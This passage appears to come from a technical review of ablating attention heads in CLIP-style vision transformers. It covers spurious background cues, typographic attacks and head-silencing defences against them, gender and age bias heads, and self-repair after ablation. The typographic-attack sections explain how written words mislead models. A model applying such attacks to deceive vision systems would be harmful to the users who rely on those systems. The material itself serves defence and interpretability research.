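| Locate-Then-Correct, predicted groups | Bird labels, names of the backgrounds, texts from a language model | ViT-L | 44.5% → 75.5% |
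| Singular directions | Weights, one average image vector, a named cue, a language model | ViT-L | 47.9% → 70.6% |
| Autoencoder features | A trained autoencoder, background labels | ViT-B-32 | 22.4% → 36.6% |

The three results for hand-picked removal on ViT-L range from 61.8% to 72.9%, a wider gap than most of those between methods. The method in *From Weights to Concepts* beats the paper's own run of hand-picked removal but not the original figure of 72.9%, which came from a model with almost the same starting accuracy. Before any heads are removed, ViT-B-32 is less than half as accurate as ViT-B-16, so it has more mistakes to correct but may also recognise the birds less well.

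Average accuracies are even harder to compare, because Balasubramanian and colleagues weight the four groups equally rather than by size. Only comparisons within a paper, with the same model, images and class texts, are much use for judging which method works better. Yeo and colleagues made the broadest one, testing their own method against three others on three sizes of CLIP, but they didn't include ranking by a word list or singular directions.

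## Heads that read written text

CLIP can classify a picture by a word written in it instead of by the object it shows. The technology news site The Decoder describes two OpenAI examples from 2021, in which CLIP recognised an apple with a handwritten note saying "iPod" as an iPod, and a dog with the word "pizza" in the picture as a pizza. Researchers call such images typographic attacks. According to the author notes of *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, Alec Radford first noticed that CLIP was learning to read, and suggested the attacks as a line of research.

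The weakness probably comes from contrastive training, because captions often repeat words that appear in the picture, such as a brand name or the text on a street sign. The word "pizza" in a photograph therefore moves the image vector towards the text vector for "pizza", much as a real pizza would. Newer models have the same problem. *Not What You Asked For* (2026), a study of household robots, cites a benchmark of 99 vision-language models in which written words lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

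Written words are a good test of head removal because researchers can add or remove a word and compare the model's answers on the same photograph. They choose the word, so they know which wrong answer to expect, and they know which patches contain it. A drop in accuracy after removing heads is also easier to interpret than on Waterbirds, where matching backgrounds had been helping the model. A picture without words has no written cue to help the model, so a drop in accuracy on it suggests that the removed heads also carried other information.

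### Where the written word enters

In *Dyslexify*, Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025) printed a wrong class name at a random place on each image of ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. They then trained two linear classifiers, called probes, on the class token at every layer of several OpenCLIP models. One probe predicted the object and the other the printed word.

The object probe's accuracy rose gradually from layer to layer. The word probe's accuracy stayed low in the early layers, rose abruptly in the second half of the network and exceeded 99% at the last layer in every model. Attention steps raised the accuracy of both probes, while MLP steps tended to lower it.

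These probes test only the class token. The patch tokens may contain the word much earlier. If they do, the abrupt rise marks the point where attention heads move the word to the class token, and those heads are the ones to remove.

### How Dyslexify chooses and silences heads

Hufe and colleagues score each head by how much of its attention falls on written text:

T(l, h) = Σₓ [ Σ_{i in text} α(i, l, h) / Σ_{i in patches} α(i, l, h) ].

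The outer sum runs over images x, and α is the class token's attention weight, as before. The images are 10,000 photographs with text added across the bottom two rows of patches. ViT-L/14 has 16 rows, so a head that spread its attention evenly would place 12.5% of it on those two rows.

In ViT-B, only a few heads scored more than two standard deviations above the average, all in the second half of the network. L6H5 scored highest. In this head, the class token attends more to the patches when the image contains words and more to itself when it doesn't. In a random pair of one attacked and one original image, the attacked image has the higher total patch attention about 89% of the time. Many of the original images with high values contain watermarks or copyright tags, so the head also responds to text that was already in the images.

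The method then builds a set of heads to remove:

1. Rank all heads by T.
2. Silence the next head together with those already chosen, and measure accuracy on ordinary and attacked images.
3. Skip the head if accuracy on attacked images doesn't rise.
4. Otherwise keep it, unless accuracy on ordinary images has fallen by a full point or more, in which case stop.
5. Also stop after ten skips in a row.

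Silencing a head means setting its update to the class token to zero. The patch tokens still receive the head's usual output. Unlike removing only the head's direct contribution, silencing also affects later layers, because they receive the changed class token. Information about the word can still reach those layers through the patch tokens.

| Model | Heads removed | Ordinary images | Attacked images | Attacked images, text blurred instead |
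|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B | 8 | 74.4% → 75.0% | 46.9% → 66.8% | 68.5% |
| ViT-L | 29 | 79.8% → 79.5% | 51.9% → 72.2% | 75.1% |
| ViT-H | 24 | 83.7% → 83.4% | 54.1% → 75.3% | 80.0% |
| ViT-G | 29 | 83.2% → 82.6% | 46.7% → 68.8% | 79.6% |
| ViT-bigG | 26 | 85.1% → 84.7% | 61.9% → 78.6% | 80.8% |

The printed words lowered ViT-L's accuracy by 27.9 points when the model was intact and by 7.3 points after the heads were removed. Across the five models, removing the heads closed 62% to 74% of the accuracy gap between ordinary and attacked images.

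Hufe and colleagues chose the heads using the same kind of printed text, so photographs of real notes are a harder test. On RTA-100, a set of 1,000 attack images from *Defense-Prefix for Preventing Typographic Attacks on CLIP* (2023), accuracy rose by 12 to 17 points. Accuracy on ordinary images fell by at most 1.7 points, for ViT-L classifying types of aircraft. In a medical model built on ViT-L, misleading labels lowered accuracy at detecting melanoma from 84.1% to 62.1%, and removing heads raised it to 81.4%.

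The last column of the table shows a simpler defence, in which a text detector finds the words and a filter blurs them. It worked better than head removal in all five models and changed accuracy on ordinary images by at most 0.3 points. But the detector has to run on every image, while head removal changes the model once.

The paper lists 288 heads for ViT-L (12 per layer), but the model has 384 (16 per layer). If the search covered only 12 heads per layer, it missed a quarter of the model's heads.

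### Finding the heads without labelled attacks

A head can attend to a word without passing on much information about it. Liu, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization*, therefore combine attention with what each patch supplies. Take a direction u in a head's output space. Let Vⱼ be the inner product of u with what token j supplies, and let F = Σⱼ αⱼVⱼ be the head's output along u. A small increase in the attention score of token j changes F at the rate

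αⱼ (Vⱼ − F).

This value is positive if the token receives attention and carries more of u than the weighted average. Let a be the average value over the text patches, counting negative values as zero, and b the same average over the other patches. The score a / (a + b) lies between 0 and 1, and a high score means the text patches raise the head's output along u more, on average, than the other patches do.

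The directions are random, and a head with 64 dimensions gets 1,024 of them. Liu and colleagues argue that some will be close to a meaningful direction. If one in 100 were close enough, 299 draws would give a 95% chance of finding at least one.

However, a head's score averages over all its directions instead of taking the best one, and u and −u are equally likely. Suppose the text patches receive half the attention and all have V = 2, while all other patches have V = 0. Then F = 1, and the score is 1 for u and 0 for −u. The average is 0.5, even though the head separates text from the rest. A high average therefore requires the text patches to also differ from one another, as patches showing different letters do.

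The method searches only the last fifth of the layers. It selects heads that score at least one standard deviation above their layer's average, or uses a threshold tuned on a small calibration set. In the selected heads, it makes the class token attend only to itself, so the class token receives nothing from the patches through those heads.

In November 2026, the same group replaced the random directions with learned ones in *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits*. For each head, they trained a sparse dictionary, similar to a sparse autoencoder, with 16 features for every dimension of the head's output. They then scored the heads in two ways, first by applying the July score to the learned features, and second with the Clarity Score, which needs no added text. The Clarity Score is the average similarity, in CLIP's own space, between the images that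 activate a feature most. A feature for cats activates on similar images and scores high, while a feature for lettering activates on images as varied as packages, book covers and watermarks and scores low.

A feature could also have low clarity because it responds to nothing in particular. To check this, the researchers silenced heads one at a time and measured how much accuracy on attacked images recovered. The rank correlation between this recovery and the Clarity Score was 0.71 in ViT-B/16 and 0.40 in ViT-H/14, so the score is useful but far from exact in the larger model. The score also fails when the images used for scoring share a few words, because CLIP treats images with the same word as similar.

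The text-based score depends on the look of writing rather than its meaning. Scrambled letters gave almost the same ranking of heads as real words in ViT-B/16 (correlation 0.98) and a similar one in ViT-H/14 (0.79). In ViT-B/16, even blank borders preserved much of the signal, so some of the selected heads may respond to borders in general.

### Accuracy and cost

The table shows averages over five OpenCLIP models. *Defense-Prefix* is a baseline that learns an extra token for the text prompts. The last column uses ImageNet-100 images to which an image editor added words, for example as neon signs or billboards.

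| Method | Ordinary images | RTA-100 | Images with edited-in words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact models | 81.5% | 55.1% | 57.7% |
| *Defense-Prefix* | 81.4% | 63.6% | 70.1% |
| Hufe and colleagues, as published | 81.0% | 68.5% | – |
| Liu and colleagues, random directions | 81.0% | 71.7% | 77.0% |
| Learned features, text-based score | 81.1% | 70.8% | 76.7% |
| Learned features, Clarity Score | 80.5% | 69.9% | 75.3% |
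| Clarity Score, heads silenced only when needed | 81.4% | 67.7% | 74.8% |

The November paper doesn't compare its method with the July one, which did slightly better on both attack sets. The November paper's largest improvement was 46.9 points, with ViT-H/14 on a small set of photographs with sticky notes, where accuracy rose from 39.4% to 86.2%. The percentages on this set are consistent with 160 images for the paper's own methods but 180 for the two earlier defences, so the comparison between them isn't exact.

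The stated loss of up to 1% on ordinary images is also an average, and ViT-bigG/14 lost 3.3 points with the Clarity Score. A gated version reduced this to 0.4 points by silencing a head only when its output is unusually large for that image. The researchers tuned the gate on labelled attack images, so this version needs labels.

They also ran a stronger control than the one for location heads on Waterbirds. For each model, they silenced 20 random sets of late heads, each the same size as the set chosen by the Clarity Score. Silencing a random set changed accuracy on attacked images by an average of −5.1 to +7.9 points, depending on the model. Silencing the chosen heads raised it by 12.8 to 23.3 points. This beat the best random set in every model, though in ViT-bigG/14 the margin was only 0.2 points.

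The costs differ far more than the accuracies:

| Method | What it measures | Images for finding the heads | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hufe and colleagues | Attention on text, then accuracy gained | Labelled ImageNet-100 training set | 6.5 hours for ViT-L on one H200 GPU |
| Liu and colleagues | Influence of text patches along random directions | 1,280 unlabelled images with added words | 14 seconds for ViT-L on one A100 GPU |
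| Learned features, text-based score | The same influence along learned features | ImageNet without labels, plus a small attack set for the threshold | 30 rounds of dictionary training, then scoring |
| Learned features, Clarity Score | Similarity of the images that activate each feature | ImageNet without labels | 30 rounds of dictionary training, then scoring |

Hufe and colleagues found that a much smaller random subset gives nearly the same heads, so their search could be considerably faster. The dictionaries seem unnecessary for the text-based score, because in the November paper's test, ranking heads by their gradients without a dictionary predicted the effect of silencing them slightly better. The dictionaries are more useful for the Clarity Score, whose accuracy dropped when one dictionary covered all the heads of a layer.

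### Comparison with the letter heads

It is uncertain how much the heads selected in the November paper overlap with those that TextSpan linked to letters, and the published examples don't match well. In ViT-L/14, Gandelsman and colleagues found one clear letter head, L22H8, and another, L23H11, with two letters among its top five texts. The November paper's examples for the same model are the two features that score highest for text, both from L23H13. TextSpan's texts for that head include a museum, a "Surreal digital collage" and "Collage of vintage magazine clippings", but no letters. L22H8 may still be among the selected heads, which are listed in full in the paper's run files.

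The results of the two methods are consistent for L22H6, which TextSpan linked to animals and the November method didn't select. The November method also left out L21H5, although "Artwork featuring typographic patterns" is among that head's top texts.

We should expect a mismatch if a head passes on the meaning of words. The word "iPod" on a note would move such a head's output towards iPods, and "pizza" would move it towards pizza. Over many images, the head's texts would then cover unrelated subjects, and a reader would call the list mixed. Texts about single letters would fit a head that carries the shapes of letters.

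TextSpan also covers only the last four layers. L6H5, the head that Hufe and colleagues ranked highest in ViT-B, is outside those layers and the ones Liu and colleagues searched. Yet both groups raised ViT-B's accuracy on RTA-100 by about 12 points, to 68.3% and 68.7%. Information about a word seems to pass through several heads in succession, so researchers can interrupt it at more than one point.

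### The loss of reading

Hufe and colleagues measured how much reading ability their models lost using IIIT5K, a test in which a model matches a picture of a word to the right entry in a list. With short lists, accuracy fell from 65.8% to 35.5% in ViT-L and from 63.5% to 51.3% in ViT-H. With longer lists, ViT-L fell from 35.8% to 15.3%. The models can still recognise some words, but the researchers advise against using them where reading matters. That would include identifying products by their labels or searching scanned documents.

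Neither 2026 study measured this loss. Both tested generative vision-language models, but only on questions that require the model to ignore the text. These models often use all the patch tokens, so changing only the class token may not protect them. The researchers instead set the selected heads' entire output to zero. In the July study, accuracy on attacked images rose by at most 2.4 points, and InternVL3.5 hardly improved. In the November study, zeroing random heads in Gemma3-12B worked as well as zeroing the selected ones on the easy and medium questions.

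*Inducing Dyslexia in Vision Language Models* simulates dyslexia by removing units that respond selectively to written words. This impaired reading but left general visual and language comprehension intact. The result suggests that reading can be separated from such a model's other abilities, but not that a model can ignore misleading words and still read useful ones. The gated version from November doesn't solve the problem of separating misleading words from useful ones, because it silences the heads when they respond strongly, which is most likely when the picture contains writing.

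## Heads that carry gender and age

Researchers can't easily change a person's gender in a photograph and leave the rest unchanged, so studies of gender and age in CLIP mostly compare photographs of different people in the same occupation. If CLIP recognises the occupation more often in photographs of men than of women, gender may be acting as a spurious cue. *Pruning the Paradox* found that removing heads with consistent labels often reduced gender skew, but it didn't test other heads for comparison. *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues, 2026) searched directly for heads that carry demographic cues and compared them with other heads.

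### Measuring the bias

Yasser and colleagues used the OpenCLIP ViT-L-14 model and FACET, a set of photographs labelled with people's occupation, gender and age. They left out ten classes, such as "student" and "patient", that the model predicted too often. This left 25,416 images of 42 occupations, on which the intact model's accuracy was 64.30%.

Their bias measure, Cramér's V, shows how strongly CLIP's answers depend on the group a person belongs to. For one occupation, take a table with a row for each group and a column for each predicted occupation. Let O be the count in a cell, and E the count expected if the answers didn't depend on the group. Then

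χ² = Σ (O − E)² / E and V = √(χ² / (N × (min(G, K) − 1))),

where N is the number of images, G the number of groups and K the number of predicted occupations. V is 0 if every group gets the same mix of answers, and 1 if the dependence is as strong as possible.

For example, suppose CLIP labels 60 of 100 male doctors "doctor" and 40 "nurse", but labels 20 of 100 female doctors "doctor" and 80 "nurse". If the labels were independent of gender, we would expect 40 "doctor" and 60 "nurse" labels for each gender. Each of the four counts differs from its expected value by 20, so χ² is 33.3 and V is √(33.3 / 200) = 0.41. V doesn't depend on which label is correct, so a model that labelled every doctor "nurse" would score 0.

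In the intact model, 19 of the 42 occupations showed a statistically significant gender disparity, and seven showed an age disparity. CLIP recognised 37.2% of the male doctors and 13.4% of the female ones, and labelled 78.2% of the female doctors "nurse". The 55 images of non-binary people were too few to test.

### Choosing the heads

To find heads that carry gender or age, Yasser and colleagues wrote five short texts for each occupation and for each of six demographic groups: male, female, non-binary, young, middle-aged and older. The texts for "female" include "Woman" and "Feminine face". They averaged each set of five text vectors to get one vector per group or occupation.

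For each head and occupation, they then averaged the head's output over all images of that occupation and computed its cosine similarity with these vectors. A head qualifies if, for at least one occupation,

|s₁| − |s₂| > τ_gap and |s_occ| > τ_occ.

Here s₁ and s₂ are the two demographic similarities with the largest absolute values, s_occ is the similarity to the occupation, and the two τ are thresholds. The first condition selects heads that match one group more than the others. The second excludes heads that are only weakly related to the occupation.

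This test is indirect because it doesn't compare the head's output for women with its output for men. A head that pushed every image equally towards "woman" could qualify, even though mean ablation would leave that push in place.

The procedure selected four heads for gender: L21H2, L21H10, L22H14 and L23H4. As a separate check, Yasser and colleagues ran TextSpan after adding the 42 occupations and six demographic groups to 3,497 general descriptions. TextSpan assigned L23H4 texts about both women and men. The head's gender label doesn't depend on the added texts, since "A photo of a woman" and "A photo of a man" were already among its top five texts when Yeo and colleagues ran TextSpan on ImageNet.

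### The effect of removing them

The control uses random heads from the same layers as the selected heads, because early heads have little direct effect. For the four gender heads, each random set has two heads from layer 21, one from layer 22 and one from layer 23. The random rows below are averages over ten sets.

| Heads replaced by their averages | Accuracy | V for gender | V for age |
|---|---|---|---|
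| None | 64.30% | 0.381 | 0.224 |
| Four gender heads | 64.72% | 0.362 | – |
| Four random heads | 64.16% | 0.381 | – |
| Three age heads | 64.50% | 0.366 | 0.222 |
| Three random heads | 63.87% | – | 0.226 |

Removing the gender heads lowered V by 0.019, or 5% of its original value, so most of the measured disparity remained. Accuracy rose by 0.42 points, or about 107 images. The drop in V is small but unlikely to be a generic effect of removing heads, because the standard deviation across the random sets was 0.002.

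The overall figure of 0.381 is hard to interpret. It can't be the average over the 19 occupations with significant disparities, because the five highest values range from 0.450 down to 0.255, so that average is at most 0.276. It may come from one table covering all occupations. Women and men hold different jobs in the dataset, so in that case even a perfect classifier would score above zero, and the 5% would understate the improvement.

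The effect was much larger in some occupations:

| | V: intact | V: L23H4 removed | V: all four removed | Men recognised | Women recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | 0.399 | 0.237 | 0.212 | 37.2% → 38.3% | 13.4% → 29.6% |
| Craftsman | 0.279 | 0.226 | 0.220 | 41.5% → 38.6% | 31.6% → 41.1% |

L23H4 alone accounts for 87% of the reduction for doctors and 90% for craftsmen. With all four heads removed, CLIP labelled about 41 fewer of the 179 female doctors "nurse" and recognised 29 more as doctors, so most of those no longer labelled "nurse" seem to have been labelled correctly.

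### Thresholds chosen on the test images

Yasser and colleagues tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds. For each pair, they removed the heads that qualified and measured V and accuracy on the same images they used for the final result. They kept the pair with the lowest V that didn't reduce accuracy. This selection is circular, because the reported reduction is the best of many attempts, and part of it may be specific to these photographs.

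The paper acknowledges the problem and gives three replies. The search was over thresholds, not individual heads. Random heads from the same layers had no comparable effect. The TextSpan labels and the corrected answers also support the choice independently.

The reply about thresholds is weak, since the thresholds determine which heads qualify. The random control is better evidence that these heads matter, but the random sets weren't chosen by a search. One in 16 such sets contains L23H4, so a search through many random sets would probably have found one that worked nearly as well. Choosing the thresholds on half the photographs and measuring V on the other half would remove the circularity.

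The best independent support comes from Yeo and colleagues, who used different images and a different selection rule and also found L23H4 to be the top gender head in ViT-L.

### Bias that moves elsewhere

Removing the four heads improved accuracy in 11 of the 19 occupations with gender disparities and reduced it in seven. Accuracy rose by 7.6 points for doctors and 5.7 for soldiers, but fell by 5.4 for nurses. Yasser and colleagues warn that removing a head that favours one group can shift predictions towards another and leave the model biased in a different direction. They therefore present ablation as a way to diagnose bias, not as a remedy.

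The loss for nurses resembles the loss for waterbirds on water. The intact model recognised 83.1% of the female nurses and 44.9% of the male ones, so gender probably helped it recognise the women. The paper doesn't give results for each gender after the removal, so it's unclear whether the women account for the loss.

Craftsmen are a clearer example of accuracy shifting from one group to another. The intact model recognised men more often than women by 9.9 points, but after the removal it recognised women more often by 2.5 points. It classified about 15 more women and 17 fewer men correctly, so the gap narrowed without any gain in overall accuracy for this occupation.

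As with the backgrounds in Waterbirds, an unbalanced average could also cause a shift, here towards "man" if most of the photographs show men.

### Weaker results for age

The same procedure selected L21H5, L22H4 and L23H4 as the age heads. Removing them lowered V for age by only 0.002, while removing random heads raised it by the same amount. Removing the age heads lowered V for gender much more, by 0.015, mainly because L23H4 is also one of the gender heads.

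The largest age disparity was for guards. CLIP recognised 89.3% of the young guards and 44.8% of the older ones. Removing the age heads didn't change the figure for older guards, and V rose from 0.238 to 0.247. There were only 29 older guards, so one photograph changes their accuracy by 3.4 points.

Yasser and colleagues suggest that age is spread more widely over the network than gender, but they do not rule out that their ranking works less well for age. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) provide some evidence for the first explanation in *Bias Is a Subspace, Not a Coordinate*, where they studied the final image vector of a smaller CLIP model, ViT-B/32. They trained linear classifiers to predict gender and age from the vectors of face photographs, removed the directions most useful for one of the two, and tested both predictions again.

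| Directions removed | Accuracy at predicting gender | Accuracy at predicting age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.7% | 60.2% |
| Ten for gender | 59.3% | 59.8% |
| Ten for age | 55.5% | 29.6% |

Guessing would give 50% accuracy for gender and 11.1% for the nine age groups. Removing gender barely affected age, but removing much of the age information also removed most of the gender information. Both removals were of directions in the final vector rather than heads, so we can't tell from them how many heads carry age.

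Zhao and colleagues also set 100 of the vector's 512 entries, the ones that best predicted gender, to neutral values, and a classifier could still predict gender with 94.0% accuracy. Removing four heads may likewise leave gender detectable in the vector, even if CLIP's choice of occupation depends less on gender. Yasser and colleagues didn't test whether gender was still detectable.

### Locate-Then-Correct on occupations

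Yeo and colleagues tested Locate-Then-Correct, which removes spurious heads and strengthens class heads, on GenderBias-VL, a set of generated images of women and men in each of 177 occupations. They paired each occupation with one associated with the other gender, such as pilot with flight attendant. They used 25 occupations to choose the heads and the other 152 for testing.

Their bias measure is the absolute difference in accuracy between women and men, averaged over occupations. The table gives this average in percentage points for the ten occupations where each intact model had the largest gaps.

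| Ten worst occupations | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 74.0 | 54.7 | 67.7 |
| Gender heads chosen by hand and removed | 42.2 | 42.7 | 57.8 |
| Spurious heads removed | 43.9 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| Class heads strengthened | 18.2 | 24.8 | 30.3 |
| Both steps | 10.0 | 18.0 | 27.4 |
| Both steps on random heads | 30.5 | 35.3 | 33.4 |

Removing heads chosen automatically worked about as well as removing heads chosen by hand. As on Waterbirds, most of the full method's advantage comes from strengthening the class heads. In ViT-L, these include L22H2, the head for kinds of places, which contributed most to identifying the background in Waterbirds. Whether a head is spurious depends on the task, since the setting is a misleading cue for identifying a bird but a useful one for identifying a person's job.

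In every model, the random control surprisingly left a smaller gap than removing the gender heads did. One likely reason is that the ten occupations were chosen for their extreme gaps, which almost any large change to the model would tend to narrow. The gap also shrinks if the model becomes equally bad at recognising women and men, and Yeo and colleagues don't report accuracy for this test. Over all 152 occupations, the random control increased ViT-L's average gap from 12.9 to 14.6 points, while Locate-Then-Correct reduced it to 9.8.

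Some of the remaining gap may be due to chance. The test has about 34 images per occupation, or 17 per gender if they are evenly divided. An unbiased model with 90% accuracy would then show an average gap of about eight points if its errors were independent.

Yeo and colleagues also reused the heads on FairFace, a set of face photographs. They searched it with prompts such as "A photo of a criminal person" and used MaxSkew to measure the gender balance of the top 1,000 results. With two genders, MaxSkew is the logarithm of the ratio of the larger group's share to one half, multiplied here by 100. These prompts have no right answer, so Locate-Then-Correct only removed heads.

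| MaxSkew on FairFace | ViT-B | ViT-L | ViT-H |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intact model | 31.3 | 30.1 | 13.3 |
| Heads chosen by hand | 16.8 | 26.2 | 13.9 |
| Heads chosen automatically | 16.8 | 26.2 | 12.0 |

The two methods have identical scores in ViT-B and in ViT-L, which suggests that they removed the same heads. If the scores use natural logarithms, the larger group's share fell from about 68% to 65% in ViT-L and from about 68% to 59% in ViT-B.

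*Debiasing CLIP with Neural Interventions* (2026) extends this kind of removal to ethnicity. It replaces the outputs of demographic heads with prototypes or zeros and reports less gender and ethnicity bias in image search and classification, with no loss of performance.

### Comparing the sizes of the effects

The 5% reduction in Yasser and colleagues' audit and the 67% reduction with Locate-Then-Correct in ViT-L (from 54.7 to 18.0) measure different things. The 5% is a reduction in V, which covers every difference in the mix of answers, including differences between wrong answers. The 67% is a reduction in the accuracy gap, which counts only correct answers. The 5% figure also covers all 42 occupations, while the 67% figure covers the ten worst. Locate-Then-Correct also strengthens heads as well as removing them.

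The two studies can be compared more closely by how much removal alone reduced accuracy gaps. In the audit, it cut the gap for doctors by about 15 points, from 23.8 to 8.7. In the other study, automatic removal in ViT-L cut the gap on the ten worst occupations by 11 points. The effects are therefore similar in size for strongly biased occupations, although doctors are one of the audit's most favourable examples.

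Real photographs of women and men in the same job may also show different objects and places. Hirota, Hachiuma and colleagues (2025), in *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks*, trained a classifier to guess gender on FACET from only a list of the objects in each picture, and it was right 70.6% of the time. When they blacked out 10% of the objects, MaxSkew for a CLIP ViT-L/14 changed by 17.8%. MaxSkew and V aren't interchangeable, but the audit's 5% change in V is small compared with the change in MaxSkew from hiding a few objects.

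## When removing a head changes nothing, or the wrong thing

When Yasser and colleagues removed three heads they had linked to age, CLIP's age disparity hardly changed. Perhaps the heads didn't carry the cue, or other components carried it too, or the model never used it to choose an answer. A rise in accuracy after a removal can be just as hard to interpret, because removing heads unrelated to the cue sometimes raises accuracy too.

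### Self-repair and redundancy

When researchers remove one component of a network, later components often change in ways that offset part of the loss. This is known as self-repair, and most of the evidence for it comes from language models. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measure it on the model's score for the correct next word:

self-repair = change in the score − change in the head's direct contribution.

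Suppose a head directly adds 0.5 to the score. Removing it would lower the score by 0.5 if nothing else changed. If the score falls by only 0.2, the rest of the network has compensated for the other 0.3.

Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of single heads with outputs from unrelated text, and found self-repair for many late heads in several families of models. The repair was usually incomplete and varied greatly from word to word. Sometimes it exceeded the loss, so the model did better without the head. In other cases, later components did worse after the removal, which they call downstream breakage.

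Part of the repair comes from later components that normally cancel some of what a head writes. If a head adds 1.0 to a score and later neurons subtract 0.7 in response, removing the head also ends the subtraction, so the score falls by only 0.3. *Copy Suppression* (2023) found, for example, that when three heads that copy a name to the output were removed from the language model GPT-2 Small, two later heads with the opposite effect accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

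Layer normalization also contributes, because it divides the final vector by a number proportional to the vector's length. Removing a head tends to shorten the vector, so the remaining contributions grow. If S and S′ are the divisors before and after the removal, the score changes by

(S/S′ − 1) × score + (S/S′) × change in the direct contribution.

With a score of 12, a ratio of 1.02 and a lost contribution of 0.5, the score changes by 0.24 − 0.51 = −0.27, so a 2% rescaling offsets almost half the loss. Rushing and Nanda estimate that rescaling offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but they treat this as a rough figure.

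The final rescaling should matter less in CLIP, where the length of the image vector doesn't affect which class scores highest. It can affect the answer only by changing the balance between the rescaled part and the learned constant β. The normalization steps inside the network can still have a larger effect.

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that self-repair isn't a reaction to the removal at all. They took four language models that judged statements true or false, and gradually changed the signal from the one or two neurons that mattered most. A later unit's contribution E followed a straight line,

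E(λ) = own + γλ,

where λ is 1 in the intact model, 0 when the signal favours neither answer and −1 when it favours the opposite one. Of 81 later units, 68 had a slope γ reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Units with a negative slope offset part of the signal even in the intact model, and a removal only ends this opposition. The evidence covers one task and a known circuit in GPT-2 Small, where seven of the ten heads tested fitted the line.

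The λ scale also shows why the choice of average matters on Waterbirds. A replacement value v puts an image at

λ = 2(m − v) / Δ,

where m is the midpoint between the signals for the two backgrounds, and Δ is the opposite background's signal minus the image's own. In the earlier invented example, the location heads added +0.40 for water and −0.30 for land, so m is +0.05. Their average over the training set, which has mostly land backgrounds, was −0.12. This puts land images at λ = +0.49 and water images at −0.49. Land images therefore keep about half of their background signal, while water images get half of the signal for land.

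Removing a single head can also fail without any self-repair, because several heads carry the same cue. *Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) studied generative vision-language models on pictures that conflict with their general knowledge. In Qwen-VL 7B, removing 21 heads together changed some of the model's answers, but for 85.5% of these, no single removal was enough. In PaliGemma 3B the figure was 35.3%, and one head produced 60.3% of the group's effect. Single removals still reduced the margin between answers by 0.2 to 1.7 points, so measuring margins can reveal an effect that counting changed answers misses.

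CLIP shows signs of self-repair too, as Gandelsman and colleagues concluded from averaging out a layer's neurons.

### A null result on chest X-rays

Muhumuza and Kalenzi (2026), in *Spurious Attention Heads in Vision Transformers*, attribute a failed removal to redundancy. They studied ordinary vision transformers, not CLIP, and chose heads by their attention patterns instead of text labels. The possible cue was the lettering that hospitals stamp in the corner of chest X-rays.

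On one X-ray, head L8H10 of a ViT-Base/16 pretrained on ImageNet placed 34.6% of its attention on a single corner patch, while none of the other 143 heads placed more than 12.4% on any patch. In 123 of 200 X-rays (62%), the average patch in the top-left corner received more than twice as much of L8H10's attention as the average patch in the centre.

Muhumuza and Kalenzi then painted over the corner with texture resembling the surrounding tissue. Attention to the corner fell in 158 of the 200 images. In the 123 affected images, attention to the lungs rose by a factor of 1.52 on average, and in the other 77 it stayed about the same (a factor of 0.99). This is good evidence that the lettering attracts the head's attention.

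They next removed the head from two classifiers that others had fine-tuned on X-rays, and counted how many diagnoses changed. In the first classifier, they also set heads L7H2 and L9H3 to zero.

| Removal | Affected images changed | Other images changed | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| L8H10, first classifier | 4.9% | 5.2% | 0.340 |
| L8H10, second classifier | 0.8% | 0.0% | 0.435 |
| Three heads, first classifier | 9.8% | 11.7% | 0.532 |

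None of the removals had a specific effect on the affected images. Muhumuza and Kalenzi conclude that other components also carry the annotation signal, and that tests of a model's answers can't detect it. They argue that the signal can't simply be weak, because the painting experiment confirmed it and removing three heads doubled the overall share of changed diagnoses.

A simpler explanation is that the classifiers didn't rely on the lettering. The painting experiment measured attention, not diagnoses, and a head can attend to a patch without passing on anything that affects the answer. The extra changes after removing three heads were at least as common in the unaffected images, as would be expected if the removal caused general damage.

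The choice of heads weakens the redundancy argument further. Muhumuza and Kalenzi selected L7H2 and L9H3 because their attention was concentrated, but neither head put more than about 9% of its attention on a single patch, and they don't show that the heads attend to lettering. They also found the heads in the pretrained network but removed them from other classifiers. L8H10 behaved the same way after they fine-tuned the network themselves, but they don't report checking it in the two classifiers they tested. The samples are also so small that the 95% margin of error on the difference between 9.8% and 11.7% is about nine percentage points, so the tests could have missed a moderate specific effect.

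The painted images could help decide between the two explanations. If a classifier gives the same diagnoses for the original and painted images, it doesn't rely on the lettering, and there is nothing for removing heads to correct. If the diagnoses differ, and still differ as much after the removal, the cue must reach the output through parts of the model that weren't removed.

The paper also concludes that removing components can't fix shortcuts of this kind. Hufe and colleagues' results with CLIP count against such a general claim, because silencing heads recovered most of the accuracy lost to printed words. Their models clearly relied on those words, since adding one to a photograph changed the answers.

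### Direct contribution or forward pass

Researchers mean different things by removing a head:

| What they change | What later layers receive | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The head's direct contribution to the image vector | The head's original output | Gandelsman and colleagues, on Waterbirds |
| The head's update to the class token | A changed class token, and patch tokens that still contain the head's output | Hufe and colleagues |
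| The head's output for every token | Changed tokens throughout | *From Weights to Concepts*, for directions within heads |

Replacing only a head's direct contribution rules out self-repair, because later components receive the same input as before, but that input still includes the cue. Removing the head during the forward pass (the model's normal run from image to output) takes the cue away from later components too, but the result then includes how they respond to the removal.

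For example, suppose a head in layer 21 adds 0.40 to the "waterbird" score when it detects a lake, and a head in layer 23 responds to that output by adding another 0.15. Replacing the first head's direct contribution removes 0.40 and leaves the 0.15 in place. Removing the head during the forward pass removes the full 0.55. If the later head instead subtracts 0.15, replacing the direct contribution still lowers the score by 0.40, but removing the head during the forward pass lowers it by 0.25.

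The two kinds of removal should therefore differ more for a head in layer 20 than for one in layer 23, the last layer. Gandelsman and colleagues removed location heads from several late layers, so their Waterbirds result may understate or overstate the effect of a full removal.

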